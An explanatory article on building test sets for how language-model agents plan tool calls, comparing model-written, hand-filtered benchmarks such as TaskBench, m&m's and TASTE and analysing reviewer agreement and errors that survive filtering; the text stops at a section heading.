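# Testing How Language-Model Agents Plan Tool Use with Model-Written, Hand-Filtered Test Sets

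## What is a test set of tool-use plans, and why let a model write it?

A test set of tool-use plans is a collection of user requests, each with the tools an agent may use and a plan that counts as correct. An agent is a language model that can operate other software. It picks a function, fills in the inputs, reads the result and decides what to do next. Researchers use these sets to measure how well an agent can choose several such actions, order them and carry results from one to the next. Since 2023 many groups have had a strong language model write the requests, and often the correct plans as well, and then had people review the output and remove the bad items. The method is cheap and quick, but it is less clear how far to trust the resulting scores.

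### The kimono example

Suppose a user uploads a photo of someone in an unfamiliar garment and asks what the garment is and what it means in its home culture. *m&m's* (Ma, Huang et al., 2024) uses this case to introduce a test set whose tasks mix text, images and sound. An agent with an image classifier and a Wikipedia search can answer in two steps. It sends the photo to the classifier, which returns the label "kimono". It then searches Wikipedia for that word and writes its answer from the article summary that the search returns.

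The classifier and the search are tools, meaning functions that the agent can call. The plan is the ordered set of calls together with their arguments, the inputs that each call needs. Formally, Ma and colleagues treat a plan as a sequence of tool calls in which any call may take the output of an earlier one as an argument. In their notation the kimono plan looks roughly like this:

```
[
  {"id": 0, "name": "image classification",
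   "args": {"image": "photo.jpg"}},
  {"id": 1, "name": "wikipedia simple search",
   "args": {"text": "<node-0>.text"}}
]
```

The expression `<node-0>.text` stands for whatever text step 0 returns. The plan doesn't contain the word "kimono" because that word isn't known until the classifier has run. This dependence on earlier results is the main reason planning is harder than picking tools from a list. An agent can choose both of the right tools and still plan badly, for example by searching Wikipedia for "garment in photo" instead of the classifier's output.

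A trajectory is the record of the calls the agent then makes, the tools' replies and the final answer. One plan can lead to different trajectories, for instance if a search times out in one run and works in the next. A model's output can also vary between runs, so Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs several trials of each task.

A test item contains the request, the tools, any inputs (here the photo) and a reference plan, which the test set treats as correct. Not every set supplies all of these. Ma and colleagues criticise some earlier sets for naming image files that do not exist, so nobody can run the plans. Other sets have no reference plan. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, thought it infeasible to fix one correct path per test request, because the live web services they used kept changing and a request could have endlessly many solutions. When a task changes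 something, such as a booking or a playlist, the reference can be the state the agent should leave behind, whatever path it took. The kimono request changes nothing, so a test of it has to check the plan or the answer.

The model that writes items is the generator, and the model under test is the candidate. For the kimono pair of tools, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of each tool and the name of an image file, and asked it for two natural-sounding requests that mentioned neither tool. A rule-based program then built the reference plan. In the next step, called hand filtering, three annotators read all 4,427 items and discarded those they did not unanimously approve, leaving 1,565. The group selected 882 of these for its evaluation.

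### Planning ahead, choosing the next step, finishing the task

The same request can test quite different abilities. A tester can show the agent the request and the tool list and ask for both steps before any tool runs. The tester can instead show the agent that the classifier has just returned "kimono" and ask what to do next. A third option is to let the agent carry out the whole task and check only whether the user gets a correct explanation.

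Agents can be good at one kind of planning and poor at another. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on writing whole plans and on choosing next steps. Each next-step item gave the model part of a trajectory and asked for the following one to three actions. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced a correct whole plan 19.5% of the time and correct next steps 57.6% of the time. The gap was much smaller for the newer models GPT-5 (74.5% and 77.4%) and Gemini 3 Pro (71.3% and 80.1%). A gap also appeared when both kinds of question were drawn from the same 300 samples.

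Ma and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite in 2024. Every model they tried chose tools better when it wrote the whole plan at once than when it went step by step. GPT-4 got the full sequence of tools right in about 71% of cases when it planned all at once and 62% when it went step by step. The two results probably do not conflict, because "step by step" meant different things. In the 2024 experiment, the agent had to build the entire plan one action at a time, and models tended to stop as soon as a tool reported success. In the kimono case, such an agent would name the garment and never explain it. The candidates in the 2026 test only had to continue a trajectory that somebody else had begun, and the test did not score whether they would have reached the end. A claim that a model "plans well step by step" therefore means little unless we know which set-up was used.

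Even if users care only about the finished task, the usual reason to test planning separately is to diagnose failures. Suppose the agent wrongly tells the user that the garment is a bathrobe. It may have skipped the classifier and guessed, which is a planning failure, or it may have planned correctly and received the label "bathrobe" from a poor classifier. Both runs fail, but the first calls for a better planner and the second for a better classifier. Ma and colleagues removed 349 items whose plans all three annotators had approved, because the tools gave poor results when the plans ran, in some cases returning nothing.

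Failures in realistic settings are mixed in this way. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, ran 20 models on tasks with real tools and used software to sort about 6,900 failures by cause. About 37% involved the tool calls, for example a malformed call, a wrong tool or no call at all. The other 63% had other causes, often stopping too early or combining the tools' replies incorrectly. These two groups do not correspond exactly to planning and execution, since picking the wrong tool is a planning mistake but is counted as a tool-call failure.

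A planning score is no substitute for testing how well the agent carries out tasks, however. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o draft plans for 200 simulated customer-service tasks from a test called τ²-bench, revise them after a critique, and carry out both versions under the same conditions. Revision raised the share of plans judged correct from 35% to 65.5%, but it raised the average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, only from 0.56 to 0.63. The plans' judged quality may have improved more than the results partly because the critique and the judging used the same criteria. The group offers its test as a complement to tests of finished tasks.

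Some abilities can also be seen only after tools return results. In another part of the same study, Sun and colleagues replaced a tool's output with an error and added a working substitute to the tool list. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute 78% of the time and GPT-4o 42%. A plan written before any tool is called can't show this ability, because no error has occurred yet.

### The case for letting a model write the items

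Writing these test sets by hand is slow and expensive. For *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recruited computer science students to write test dialogues in which an assistant uses tools. Two annotators discussed each dialogue and two more checked it, at an average cost of $8 per dialogue. The group discarded 21.5% of the 400 dialogues and kept 314. More recent tasks are longer and take more work. Each of the 127 tasks in *MCPMark* (2025) took three to five hours of an expert's time, even with agents helping, or roughly 380 to 635 hours for the set. *MedCTA* (2026), a test of agents that use clinical tools, needed about 321 hours of human work. Choosing cases and drafting questions took 72 of those hours, and clinical checking took 85. The answer key took the remaining 164, more than half the total, because people had to build and run the correct chains of tool calls.

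Li and colleagues also reported that a group of cooperating language-model agents could produce training dialogues for $0.10 each, a saving of 98%. People still produced the project's test dialogues, so the 98% is not an estimate of the saving on a test. Annotators checked 100 of the generated dialogues and found 94% usable. A few bad examples usually do little harm in training, but any bad item in a test can lead to a wrong mark.

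According to Bandi and colleagues, the expense of writing tasks and checking programs by hand has kept comparable sets below 250 tasks, too few for robust comparisons. Small sets do make scores less precise. If tasks are independent, a score of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way on 100 tasks and about three on 1,000. By contrast, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *TaskBench*, used GPT-4 to produce 17,331 items.

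Supporters also value control over what the test set covers. Shen and colleagues began with a tool graph, a diagram that links tools when one can feed or precede another, and drew from it the combination of tools that each request should need. This let them decide in advance how many items would call for one tool or ten, and whether the steps would form a simple chain or branch. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Matter of TASTE* that human authors usually think of a story first and work out the tools afterwards, so the set covers whatever combinations happened to occur to them. By starting from tool sequences instead, Keren and Calderon's group more than doubled the number of distinct tool combinations in τ²-bench.

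Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) built *E-Bench* on invented data so that the tester controls the environment. They filled databases for a game, a music service and a meeting planner, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write 323 tasks that use them. No real user's data is at risk, the services do not change between runs, and the model being tested cannot recall from its training who has booked a fictional meeting room. The group describes such a set as easy to extend and safe to release, but it kept its own tasks private so that nobody could train a model on them, since a published test can leak into training data even when its contents are synthetic.

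Tests also go out of date. Once most good models score above 90% on a test, it no longer separates them, and models now reach that point quickly. Keren and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash solved 82% to 94% of tasks on the existing version of τ²-bench, depending on the domain and the simulated user, but 28% to 61% on their generated extension. In *AutoSciBench*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) go further and feed the candidates' trajectories back to the generator, which revises the tasks to remove the shortcuts that agents have found.

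People can still write large sets if somebody pays for it. Experts wrote and verified all 1,000 tasks in Bandi and colleagues' test, which comes mainly from the company Scale AI. The group warns that automatic generation can make tasks worse and less natural, though this warning comes from a review of earlier sets, not an experiment. Tasks written by people can be flawed too. Keren and colleagues note that reviewers found dozens of invalid tasks in the original τ-bench.

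### From 2023 to 2026

Test sets from 2023 already varied in how much of the work a model did. People wrote API-Bank's test dialogues. For ToolBench, the dataset in *ToolLLM*, Qin and colleagues had ChatGPT write nearly 200,000 requests for 16,464 real web services and search for solutions to use as training data. In TaskBench, GPT-4 wrote the requests and filled in the reference plans, and people checked the results. By 2025, many new sets ran on working tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. In 2026, generators also produce much of the environment around each task, such as E-Bench's databases, and do some of the checking. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) built 285 tasks from procedural manuals, some over 50 pages long. It used formal logic to validate the checks, and a person stepped in only when automatic repair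 failed.

### Three doubts

The reference plan may be wrong, or it may be one of several right ones. An image-captioning tool could also have identified the kimono, and a candidate that used it would fail a strict comparison with the plan above. Such errors are easy to mistake for difficulty. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which describes an automatic test-generation system, treats a low score as weak evidence by itself, because a broken task or a faulty grader produces the same number as a hard task. The steep fall in Gemini 3 Flash's score on generated tasks could therefore reflect difficulty or such faults, depending on how well the checks on those tasks work.

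The test may also favour the model that wrote it, an effect known as self-bias. If the requests and the standard for a sensible plan both come from GPT-4, then GPT-4 and similar models may score higher than they would on an independent test.

Finally, the tasks may not resemble anything people ask for. One tool can accept what another returns without any user ever wanting to combine them. Three human experts rated a sample of TaskBench's requests for naturalness, which included how typical the links between tools were, and gave an average of 3.89 out of 5. They rated the requests by reading them, without comparing the requests with what users ask agents to do.

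## How are the queries and reference plans generated?

Whether a reference plan is right depends partly on whether a team produces the plan or the request first. The team can start with a request and work out a plan for it, or start with a plan and write a request that needs it. TaskBench, m&m's and the 2026 method TASTE all start with the plan, but they differ in how much of the remaining work a language model does.

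### Request first or plan first

The usual order is to write the request first and then a plan for it, as Keren and colleagues note, and ToolBench's training data followed this order too. Each reference plan is then somebody's attempt to solve the request. If a model writes the plans, they will be wrong for requests it cannot plan for, and a better agent will lose marks for disagreeing with them.

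Suppose instead that the team starts with "classify an image, then search Wikipedia for the label" and asks GPT-4 for a request that requires those two steps. GPT-4 then only has to describe a goal that the steps would achieve, which is usually easier than finding the steps. Because the team chose the tools before the request was written, a simple program can also check each finished item against that choice and discard any that don't match.

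If GPT-4 works as intended, the reference plan satisfies the request, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it is the only plan that would, or the shortest.

Shen and colleagues compared their plan-first method with one in which GPT-4 saw the whole list of tools, chose some itself and wrote the request and the plan together. Experts rated the plan-first requests 3.89 out of 5 for naturalness and the others 2.18. For complexity, the scores were 4.01 and 2.01. The two methods scored almost the same on alignment, meaning how well the plan fulfils the request, at 3.66 and 3.64.

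Equal alignment is only weak evidence against the claim that putting the plan first improves the label. The plan-first requests were harder, so equal alignment may still be an improvement. GPT-4 also wrote the final version of the plan under both methods, so the comparison does not show what happens when the plan stays fixed. Telling GPT-4 how the chosen tools connect did improve the requests. Without that information, naturalness fell to 3.44 and complexity to 3.27.

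### TaskBench: GPT-4 writes the request and completes the plan

Shen and colleagues began with three collections of tools: 23 kinds of AI model from the sharing platform Hugging Face, 40 multimedia tools such as a video downloader, and 40 everyday services such as shopping. They wrote descriptions of the everyday services but did not build the functions.

The next step was to link the tools in each collection into a tool graph. For the Hugging Face and multimedia tools, a link means that one tool outputs the type of data, such as text, that another needs as input. For the everyday services, a link means only that one tool can come before another. That graph has 1,560 links, one for every ordered pair of its 40 tools (40 × 39), so a plan drawn from it can be any selection of services in any order. The multimedia graph also has 40 tools but only 449 links.

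A program then samples a piece of the graph. The paper writes this step as a function of the graph, the shape wanted and the number of tools, which ranges from one to ten:

```
Sample(graph, mode, size) → drawn graph
```

The mode can be a single node, a chain in which each tool feeds the next, or a directed acyclic graph, in which steps can branch and merge but never loop back. For example, a plan might turn a sound recording into a picture and then stitch that picture to a photo that another tool has edited. The group sampled single nodes, chains and directed acyclic graphs in the ratio 3:7:8, and items average between 3.5 and 3.8 tools, depending on the domain.

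The drawn graph names the tools and their links but contains no arguments. Shen and colleagues describe the rest of the work, which they call Back-Instruct, as two further functions:

```
BackInstruct1(drawn graph)          → request
BackInstruct2(drawn graph, request) → task steps, complete plan
```

GPT-4 did all of this in response to one prompt. The prompt listed the sampled tools and links, and GPT-4 had to write a description of the steps, then a user request, then the complete plan with arguments. It had to keep strictly to the given graph and use each tool only once. Where a request needed a picture or a recording, it had to use a stock file name such as `example.jpg`.

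GPT-4 also had to check its own work in its response to the same prompt. For this model check, it filled in a final field with comments in the role of a strict teacher, ending with a verdict on whether the plan could run and whether it had exactly the same tools and links as the drawn graph. In a separate rule check, a program compared the tools and links in GPT-4's plan with those in the drawn graph.

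| | Hugging Face | Multimedia | Everyday services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items generated | 12,217 | 8,904 | 7,150 |
| Passed the rule check | 84.2% | 82.7% | 87.7% |
| Passed the model check | 74.0% | 78.2% | 79.6% |
| Passed both | 69.2% | 70.5% | 76.0% |
| Left after human review | 61.8% | 62.7% | 60.4% |

On average the rule check removed 15.13% of items and the model check 22.73%. The first figure means that GPT-4 changed the plan it had just received in roughly one case in seven, despite the instruction not to. People then corrected or discarded further items, which left about 60% to 63% of the original items in each domain. (The domain counts add up to 17,450, slightly more than the published total of 17,331.)

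Across the three domains, 4,348 items failed the rule check, and 1,526 of those (35%) had passed the model check. GPT-4 therefore approved about a third of the items in which its own plan demonstrably differed from the drawn one, even though its instructions included the same comparison of tools and links that the rule check made. The model check did remove many items that passed the rule check, and some of those presumably had faults that comparing graphs cannot reveal, such as a request that makes no sense. But a model's approval of its own output is weak evidence that the output is correct, at least for GPT-4 as used here in 2023.

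### m&m's: a program writes the plan

Ma and colleagues kept the tool graph and the model-written request but did not rely on GPT-4 to write most of the plan. They also used 33 working tools: 13 machine-learning models, 11 image-processing functions and 9 free public web services.

The group first built a graph linking each tool to the tools that accept its type of output, as in TaskBench. An image classifier returns a label, which is text, and the Wikipedia search accepts text, so the graph links the classifier to the search. For the kimono item, a program sampled this pair of tools as a sequence. All sequences in m&m's are unbranched chains of one to three tools.

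Ma and colleagues then gave each sequence a real input from 11 existing datasets, matching the type that the first tool requires. For a sequence that starts with the classifier, they drew photos at random from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The photo in the kimono item is `08773.jpg`.

GPT-4 then wrote two requests from a prompt containing the tool descriptions and the file name. Ma and colleagues did this for five inputs per sequence, so one sequence could yield up to ten requests.

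The prompt does not describe the picture, so GPT-4 could not ask a specific question about it, though it also could not misdescribe it. In the published request, the user names the file, wants to know more about what is in it, and asks for "a brief overview of the subject from Wikipedia", but never mentions clothing. GPT-4 followed the prompt's ban on the full tool name "wikipedia simple search", but the word "Wikipedia" still reveals the second tool to the candidate.

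After that, a rule-based program assembled the reference plan. It took the tool names and their order from the sampled sequence, the argument names from a document that describes every tool, and the first argument's value from the input. For each later step it inserted a pointer to the output of an earlier one. In the kimono plan the program filled in the following parts:

| Part of the plan | Value | Where the program got it |
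|---|---|---|
| Step 0, tool | image classification | sampled sequence |
| Step 0, argument `image` | `08773.jpg` | photo drawn from ImageNet |
| Step 1, tool | wikipedia simple search | sampled sequence |
| Step 1, argument `text` | `<node-0>.text` | output of step 0 |

Under TaskBench's method, GPT-4 would have done the work in the last column itself. It might have written "garment in photo" as the search term, an error that the program cannot make and that a comparison of tools and links might not have caught. Hand filtering was the last step. When the group ran the approved plan, the search returned a summary that describes the kimono as the national dress of Japan.

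GPT-4 wrote parts of some plans in m&m's. Two tools, text generation and image generation, take a free-text instruction as their argument, and an input copied into that argument often leaves out something the user wanted. If the input is "a shark" and GPT-4's request is for a children's book cover, the program's plan would specify only a picture of a shark. Ma and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 the request and the plan and had it rewrite these arguments, in this case to "a child-friendly book cover image of a shark". They instructed it to change nothing else and not to add or remove steps. The kimono plan uses neither tool, so the program's version was left unchanged.

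Writing the plans by program ensures that each one matches the sampled sequence, but GPT-4 may still write a request that leaves out a step or asks for something extra, which makes the plan wrong for that request. The group's claim that this method "eliminates the possibility of hallucinated and incorrect plans" is therefore true only in a narrow sense. The annotators unanimously approved only about a third of the items, so a correctly formatted plan evidently did not guarantee a matching request.

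### TASTE: a trained sampler proposes the plan

Data types are a poor guide to which tools belong together in customer service. Many of an airline's tools take a booking number, so a graph that links tools by matching types could let an agent cancel a booking and then change its flights. Keren and colleagues' method, TASTE (Task Synthesis from Tool Sequence Evolution), replaces the graph with a sampler that learns from a language model's judgments which tool sequences make sense. They used it to write new tasks for the airline, retail and telecom domains of τ²-bench.

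The sampler builds a sequence one tool at a time and considers only the two tools before the current position. It relies on two tables of counts. The table C⁺ records how often each tool followed each pair of tools in sequences that the model judged plausible, and C⁻ records the same for implausible ones. If c is the preceding pair and t a possible next tool, the probability of choosing t is

```
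S⁺(t | c) = (C⁺(c, t) + λ₀) / (total of C⁺ for c + M·λ₀)
S⁻(t | c) = (C⁻(c, t) + λ₀) / (total of C⁻ for c + M·λ₀)

P(t | c)  ∝  [ S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)^λneg ]^T(k)
```

The first two lines turn the counts into shares. M is the number of tools, and λ₀, which the group set to 0.1, is added to each tool's count so that no share is zero. The last line gives a higher probability to tools that are common in plausible sequences and rare in implausible ones. The weight λneg, which was 1 in the published runs, controls how much the implausible sequences count; at 0 they would have no effect. The sign ∝ means that the sampler rescales the results to add up to 1.

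The exponent T(k) exaggerates the differences between tools. It equals 1 + 2e^(−k/1500), where k is the number of sequences attempted so far, so it falls from 3 towards 1. The sampler therefore stays close to the best-supported choices at first and explores more freely later. Keren and colleagues call T(k) a temperature, although raising it makes sampling less random, which is the opposite of a temperature's usual effect.

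In an invented example, the agent has just looked up a booking and cancelled it, and each table holds ten continuations of this pair. A search for new flights follows six times in the plausible table and never in the implausible one, while a change to the cancelled booking's flights has the opposite counts. The totals are equal, so they cancel out, and the search gets a ratio of 6.1/0.1, or 61. The flight change gets 1/61, and a tool that follows this pair in neither table gets 0.1/0.1, or 1. With an exponent of 1, the sampler picks the search 61 times as often as the untried tool, and the untried tool 61 times as often as the flight change. The sampler can therefore still pick untried combinations, but it very rarely repeats known mistakes.

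Training starts from the tool sequences of the original τ²-bench tasks. The sampler then makes 3,000 attempts, and Gemini 3 Flash judges each new sequence after reading the company's policy and the tool descriptions. It is instructed to reject errors such as a payment without a prior payment request, but to lean towards accepting sequences that are unusual but possible. If Gemini accepts a sequence, all of its three-tool stretches go into C⁺. If it rejects one, it must also name the faulty positions, and only the stretches that end there go into C⁻, so that one bad step doesn't count against the good ones around it.

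In the airline domain, Keren and colleagues report that 6.7% of sequences were valid when they picked tools at random and 16.7% when they used counts from the existing tasks without further training. The fully trained sampler reached 86.7%. The paper also calls this figure an acceptance rate, which suggests that a model judged the sequences here too. If so, the rise shows that the sampler learned to produce sequences that Gemini accepts, but not that 86.7% of them correspond to something a customer might need.

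Asking a model for sequences directly would be simpler, but it produced fewer distinct sequences in the group's test. Of 100 airline sequences from GPT-6 Luna, 56 were distinct, compared with 68 of 100 from the sampler. The group did not compare how many in each batch were plausible.

#### From 2,000 sequences to 50 or 114

The trained sampler produces a pool of 2,000 different sequences of up to 15 calls for each domain. Many are close variants, so the next stage uses K-medoids clustering to sort them into one group for each task the new test needs (50 for airline, and 114 each for retail and telecom). K-medoids represents each group by the member with the smallest total distance to the others, which favours central examples over unusual ones.

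Distance here means the smallest total weight of the insertions, deletions and replacements of tools that turn one sequence into another. An insertion or deletion has a weight of 1. A replacement has a weight of 0.33 if both tools do similar work, 0.66 if they do different work but both read data or both change it, and 1 if one reads data and the other changes it. For example, to turn "look up the booking, cancel it" into "look up the customer, make a booking", we replace one lookup with the other (0.33) and the cancellation with a new booking (0.66), for a distance of 0.99. Plain edit distance would give 2. Keren and colleagues found that plain edit distance put sequences with different purposes in the same group.

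Two tools count as doing similar work if their names begin with the same word, as `search_direct_flight` and `search_onestop_flight` do. This rule is crude but suits τ²-bench, where names follow a pattern. Tools with less regular names would need another rule. Gemini then judges each group's representative again. If it rejects one, the nearest acceptable member of the group replaces it.

#### Writing the task around the sequence

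A sequence such as "look up customer, look up booking, search flights, change flights" does not yet specify a customer or a booking. Gemini 3 Flash adds these details in two model calls. It first invents a situation, writes instructions for the simulated user who will talk to the candidate, and fills in the arguments of every tool call. It then writes the database records that the tool calls need. Running the tool calls on these records produces the end state that serves as the label.

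One published airline task has ten calls. The customer, Liam Cohen, reschedules a delayed flight from San Francisco to New York, asks which airports the airline serves, adds two bags to another booking, asks about flights from Seattle to Los Angeles and requests a $50 travel certificate for the delay. In the first version he cooperates fully, giving his customer number and both booking numbers when asked and making one request at a time.

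Programs check that every argument has a value, that every customer and booking exists, that the records have the right format and that the reference calls run. Gemini also checks the task against the airline's policy and is instructed to reject it only if no competent agent could complete it. Finally, an agent given partial hints has to solve the task. A task that fails any of these checks goes back to the model for repair, and if it fails repeatedly, another sequence from the same group replaces it.

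The final stage makes the tasks harder. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, receives a list of tricks compiled by people, such as a user who withholds information or demands something the policy forbids. It chooses tricks that suit the task, adds misleading records to the database and rewrites the user's instructions, but the reference calls and their arguments stay the same. In the harder version, Liam tells the agent to find his booking numbers itself. He has a second, similar booking to Newark, wants to pay with a card that is not in his profile, and claims a higher membership level than he has. If a harder version repeatedly fails the checks, the system tries a milder rewrite, and if that also fails, it uses the cooperative version.

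The 278 tasks cost $725 in total, or about $2.60 each. Annotators voted on the m&m's items but not on these, so automatic checks replaced hand filtering. Keren and colleagues also applied the sampling and clustering to AppWorld, a test in which agents write code that operates simulated apps, and had GPT-5.4 write 50 tasks for it.

### Who decides what, and which errors remain

| | TaskBench | m&m's | TASTE |
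|---|---|---|---|
| Tool order | Random draw from a tool graph | Random draw from a tool graph | Sampler trained on Gemini's verdicts, then clustering |
| Request | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Gemini 3 Flash, then Gemini 3 Pro |
| Arguments | GPT-4 | Program, with GPT-4 rewriting some free text | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Final label | GPT-4's plan, if it matches the drawn graph | The program's plan | Database state after the reference calls run |

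TaskBench's rule check catches missing tools, extra tools and altered links, but it does not check the arguments. In one faulty item that Shen and colleagues found, the user wants to combine two recordings from two web addresses. The reference plan passes both addresses to a single call of a downloader that accepts only one, then passes the one result to the tool that joins recordings. A correct plan would call the downloader twice, but GPT-4 was instructed to use each tool only once, so it should have written a different request.

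The program behind m&m's rules out most errors of this kind, because it copies argument names from the tools' documentation and inserts the pointers itself. Errors can still enter through the text that GPT-4 rewrote. A page published by Ai2, where two of the m&m's authors work, shows requests from the test beside their reference plans. One user wants a picture of a woman behind her birthday cake, cropped to the upper part to show her expression. The reference plan has the image generator make a picture "focused on the upper portion" and then crops that picture to its upper part. GPT-4 also put the cropping instruction in the image-generation step, which did not need it, so the plan carries it out twice.

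In TASTE, a call with a missing booking number or a nonexistent customer fails when the system runs it, but a call can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. In the harder version of Liam's task, he demands $150, claiming that the delay affected three people. The reference arguments are the same as in the version where he asked for $50, so they are correct only if a careful agent would still decide on $50 after checking the airline's rules and the booking record.

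Plan-first generation may also combine tools that don't belong together, a problem that request-first generation largely avoids. Tools can have matching data types without making sense in sequence. Another faulty TaskBench item asks for articles about climate change, an analysis of their sentiment, and a translation of any that are not in English. Its reference plan searches for articles, analyses their sentiment, and then sends the sentiment result to the translator. All three tools handle text, so the links are valid, but the translator receives a word such as "positive" instead of an article. Ai2's page has a stranger case from m&m's, in which a calculator scores the romantic compatibility of two characters from *Twilight*, a second tool looks up a fact about that number, and a third judges whether the fact is positive or negative. This plan runs correctly and the request calls for every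 step, but it is hard to imagine a user making that request.

TASTE's plausibility judge is meant to reject implausible sequences of tool calls, and it probably catches the worst ones. But the model writing the task still has to supply a reason for every call in the remaining sequences. In a published retail task, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time saying she closed it by accident, an excuse Gemini apparently added to justify the repeated call.

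Extra steps like these make a good plan more likely to differ from the reference. In one m&m's item, the user wants a short fact about the number 2 and then a longer passage based on it. The reference plan looks up a fact, summarises it and expands the summary. A plan that skips the summary would serve the user equally well, since the fact is already short.

Ma and colleagues also generated alternative plans to allow for some other correct answers. They looked for tools with inputs and outputs compatible with the original tool's, asked GPT-4 for tools with the same function, and checked the candidates by hand. For the image classifier, this produced three substitutes: image captioning, answering questions about an image, and object detection. They then combined the approved substitutes at every position in a plan. This would cover a plan that used captioning to identify the kimono, but not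 one that skipped an unnecessary step, because every alternative has as many steps as the original. The substitutes were also approved for each tool without checking whether they worked for each request. For example, a caption such as "a woman standing in a garden" is a valid search term for Wikipedia, but it would not lead to an article about kimonos.

TASTE avoids much of this difficulty because it scores the final state of the database. An agent that never lists the product categories still leaves the database in the correct state, so it passes. This scoring also doesn't measure whether the agent answered the customer's question about those categories.

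## What does checking by hand remove, and what does it miss?

Hand filtering removes many bad items, but only those whose errors reviewers notice. Reviewers tend to approve wrong plans that read well, and some faults appear only when the tools run. Strict filtering also discards good items, probably more hard ones than easy ones. Test-set builders often report their reviewers' agreement rate, but a high rate doesn't rule out any of these problems.

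### The m&m's review

Three computer science students reviewed m&m's for Ma and colleagues. They gave an item a 1 if the plan could "resolve the query perfectly" and a 0 otherwise. All three gave a 1 to 1,565 of the original 4,427 items, or 35%. The three pairs of reviewers gave matching ratings 74.95%, 81.43% and 70.88% of the time, an average of 75.75%.

Some of that average agreement could be due to chance, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most possible beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper gives no kappa, but we can calculate one from its figures if the agreement rates cover all 4,427 items.

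With three reviewers and two possible ratings, the reviewers either all agree or split two to one. In a split, only one of the three pairs agrees. If u is the share of unanimous items, then

```
average pairwise agreement = u + (1 − u)/3
0.7575 = u + (1 − u)/3,  so  u ≈ 0.636
```

The reviewers were therefore unanimous on about 2,817 items. Taking away the 1,565 approvals leaves about 1,252 unanimous rejections, and the remaining 1,610 items were splits. We don't know how many splits had two approvals and how many had one, so the overall share of 1s, p, could be anywhere from 47% to 60%. The agreement expected by chance is p² + (1 − p)², which comes to between 0.500 and 0.518. This gives

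```
kappa = (0.7575 − chance) / (1 − chance) ≈ 0.50 to 0.52
```

Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, cite a traditional scale on which values below 0.4 are poor and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial. The m&m's figure falls between these ranges. The researchers advise against using any such number as a pass mark, because what counts as good agreement depends on the task and how much interpretation it needs.

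Judging plans seems to require a fair amount of interpretation. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), two people judged whether 100 agent runs had kept to the structure of a declared plan. They agreed on 71%, with a kappa of 0.35. By contrast, five people who checked 600 items for *MIRROR* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own abilities, reached a kappa of 0.85. They were checking different material, so the comparison shows only that low agreement isn't inevitable when people check test items.

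Based on m&m's agreement rates, one reviewer disagreed with both of the others on about 18% of items, another on 11%, and the third on 7%. A single 0 removed an item, so which items were kept depended partly on who reviewed them.

### Faults that reading cannot reveal

Three people unanimously approved a set of plans, but Ma and colleagues later removed 349 of them (22%) because they gave poor results. In some of the removed plans, the second tool in the chain was a question-answering tool that returned an empty answer.

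Some of these plans may have been right, since a better question-answering model might have found the answer. Others may have sent the tool a text that didn't contain the answer, which is closer to a planning mistake. The published count doesn't separate these cases.

In either case, a reviewer who only reads the plan is unlikely to find the fault. The kimono plan passes `<node-0>.text` to Wikipedia and looks the same whether the classifier returns "kimono" or "bathrobe", so the reviewer has to guess how the classifier will label the photo.

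### Wrong plans that look right

In an invented example, 60% of the raw plans are correct, and each of the three reviewers approves 90% of the correct plans and 20% of the wrong ones. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, all three approve 73% of the correct plans (0.9³) and 0.8% of the wrong ones (0.2³). Out of 1,000 raw plans, about 437 correct and 3 wrong ones remain, so about 0.7% of the finished set is wrong.

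Now suppose that a quarter of the wrong plans look right to everyone, so that each reviewer approves 90% of them too. There are 100 such plans in the 1,000, and about 73 survive, along with 2 of the other wrong plans. About 75 of the 513 surviving plans, or 15%, are then wrong.

| Reviewers who must all approve | Wrong plans left if reviewers err independently | Wrong plans left if a quarter of them look right | Correct plans kept |
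|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 21.7% | 90% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 16.1% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 14.7% | 73% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 14.3% | 59% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 14.3% | 35% |

Adding reviewers barely helps in this second case. They remove the obvious errors but approve convincing wrong plans at the same rate as correct ones. The raw set contains 100 convincing wrong plans for every 600 correct ones, so at least one in seven of the approved plans will be wrong, however many people vote. Each extra reviewer also discards more correct plans.

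Agreement figures don't reveal the problem either. Pairs of reviewers agree 76% of the time in the first case (kappa 0.50) and 78% in the second (kappa 0.48). Both results are close to those of m&m's, although the share of wrong plans is 20 times as large in one finished set as in the other. No statistic based only on the votes could find these wrong plans, because the reviewers treat them exactly like correct ones.

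Plausibility bias is the tendency to write or approve items because they read well, whether or not they are correct or typical. A possible example is the TaskBench plan that passes two web addresses to a downloader that accepts only one. The plan uses the right tools in the right order, so a reviewer has to know the downloader's limits to catch the error.

Language models may be especially prone to such errors. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers tune most models on people's ratings, which may teach a model to produce plans that people find trustworthy instead of plans that are correct. In m&m's, a program wrote most of each plan, so the risk there lies more in requests that seem to match their plans but don't quite.

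Nobody knows how common convincing errors are in these test sets, so the figure of a quarter is an assumption. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) provides evidence that checkers can share blind spots. It tested 14 language models as checkers of labels, and all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels. If the models had erred independently and at the same rate, each would have had to miss about 91% of the invalid labels to produce that result. People may share fewer blind spots than models do, since many models learn from similar data.

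In *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), two separate runs of a language model labelled the same records of tool use. The paper notes that even if the runs agree perfectly, both may have missed or mislabelled the same things.

### People shown a model's answer tend to accept it

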